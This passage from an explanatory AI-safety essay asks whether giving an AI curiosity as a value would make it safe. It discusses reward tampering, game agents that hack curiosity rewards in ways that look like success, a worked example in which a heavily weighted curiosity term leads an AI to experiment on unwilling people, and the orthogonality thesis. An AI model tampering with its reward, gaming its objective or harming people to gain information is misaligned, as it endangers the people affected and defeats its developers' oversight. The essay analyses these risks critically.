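Some designs might weaken these incentives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that an advanced system could in principle discover how to tamper with its reward function, but it also proposes designs that give the agent no incentive to do so. These designs would not obviously prevent an AI from building a larger screen, because building one does not change the reward function.

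It is therefore fair to call agents harmless if they are short-sighted or can't affect their surroundings, which covers all the game-playing agents. Developers would probably also notice an AI that did nothing but watch static, and retrain it. They would be less likely to notice a failure that looks like success, as when a trapped agent scored well in Bank Heist.

### Curiosity among other values

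An AI doesn't have to have curiosity as its only goal. Most researchers add curiosity to a task reward with some weight β, and designers could do the same for an AI that cares about people:

value = concern for people + β × learning

Suppose that an experiment on unwilling people would reduce the first term by 100 and increase learning by 30. With β = 0 the AI has no curiosity and leaves the people alone. With β = 1 it also leaves them alone, since it would gain 30 and lose 100. With β = 4 the learning is worth 120, so the AI runs the experiment. In this example only the concern for people protects them, and curiosity weakens that protection.

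In other cases curiosity and concern for people would support each other. An AI that cared about people might help them keep a dying language because they wanted it kept, and curiosity would give the AI a second reason. But if the AI could increase the learning term almost without limit, as it could with ever more encryption devices, enough learning would outweigh any fixed amount of concern. To prevent this, the designers would have to cap the curiosity reward or make protecting people a firm rule.

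The model that best described people's behavior in the picture experiment has a similar structure. It estimates how much future money and novelty each button will bring, and adds the two with different weights. Novelty still carried some weight after people had found the 4-franc prize, so they kept taking detours that earned them nothing.

It is more plausible that a curious AI would be safe if it also had other values, but adding them gives up the main attraction of Musk's plan. If the AI's concern for people is what protects them, designers again have to choose that concern and make the AI really have it.

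### Curious behaviour without valuing curiosity

Some people expect curiosity to come free with intelligence, because an AI that never investigated anything could not become very capable. Soares answers this in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* by separating three things that the word covers:

- the enjoyment of finding things out, which people value for its own sake
- the drive that evolution used to make animals investigate
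- the behaviour that helps any mind work out how the world works, such as noticing a surprise and looking for its cause

He accepts that a capable AI will need the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will value discovery for its own sake. Similarly, an AI can avoid being hit by a truck without fearing death, because being crushed would stop it from finishing its work.

An AI could instead estimate how useful each piece of information is likely to be. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that some discoveries can't be planned, as when someone digs up an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and finds treasure. They reply that people are selective even when idly curious. People investigate squawking in the bathroom, but they don't check every morning that their hands are still attached. An AI could study which oddities were useful to investigate in the past and look into similar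 ones, without enjoying it. Offering to make discovery pleasant for such an AI would be like offering a person a drug that makes them love opening car doors. Opening the door is useful for getting into the car, and a person who loved it for its own sake might never drive anywhere.

Once an AI knows enough, it matters in practice whether it values discovery or only uses it. The cheesecake AI explores for a million years and then stops, because by then another recipe is not worth the effort. If it had kept people alive as a source of information, it would have no further use for them.

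One commenter on Soares's post objects that he describes a finished superintelligence but not how it came about. A system that is still learning can't yet calculate what information is worth, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way to train it. The commenter therefore expects powerful minds to have such drives unless developers work hard to avoid them. The objection has some force, because developers already add curiosity rewards to language model training.

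Another commenter thinks curiosity is useful only to certain kinds of learner. A kitten has to play because it can't copy an adult cat's brain, whereas a robot cat could start with all the skills of earlier models. A large fleet of robots might not need curiosity at all, because each robot could commit to one theory of the world and act on it until the robot succeeded or broke, and the whole fleet would learn from the result.

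*If Anyone Builds It* concedes part of the first commenter's point. An AI that was rewarded for exploring early in training might keep messy drives of its own, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect these to differ from human curiosity. Current evidence doesn't show how likely such drives are to last. But if they arose as a by-product of training, nobody would have chosen which kind of curiosity the AI ended up with.

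### Several goals under one name

The kind of curiosity reward matters because different rewards lead capable agents to pursue different things. Suppose a building contains a very fast coin-flipping machine, an encryption device and a library. An agent that maximizes surprisal will settle at the coin-flipping machine, one that maximizes compression progress will prefer the encryption device, and one that maximizes exact information gain will go to the library. All three will explore the building first, because they have to find out what it contains. An observer who saw only this stage might conclude that intelligent agents converge on curiosity.

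Making the three agents more intelligent would not make them converge as long as each keeps its own goal, because each would only get better at achieving it. Anyone who claims that all minds converge on curiosity therefore has to explain which of these goals they converge on, and why agents that started with the others would switch.

The orthogonality thesis would explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it. Theorists gave their ideal agents fixed rewards by definition, so the models can't show whether a real superintelligence would keep such a goal after thinking about it. The agents in games were far too simple to think about their goals. The examples also cover only a few goals, all related to learning, while the thesis is about almost any goal.

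The alarm example does refute the narrower claim that perfect planning is enough to make an agent seek knowledge. A believer in convergence can deny that a perfect planner devoted to surprisal is truly intelligent, but this makes good goals part of the definition of intelligence. A company could still build a machine that plans superbly and lacks those goals.
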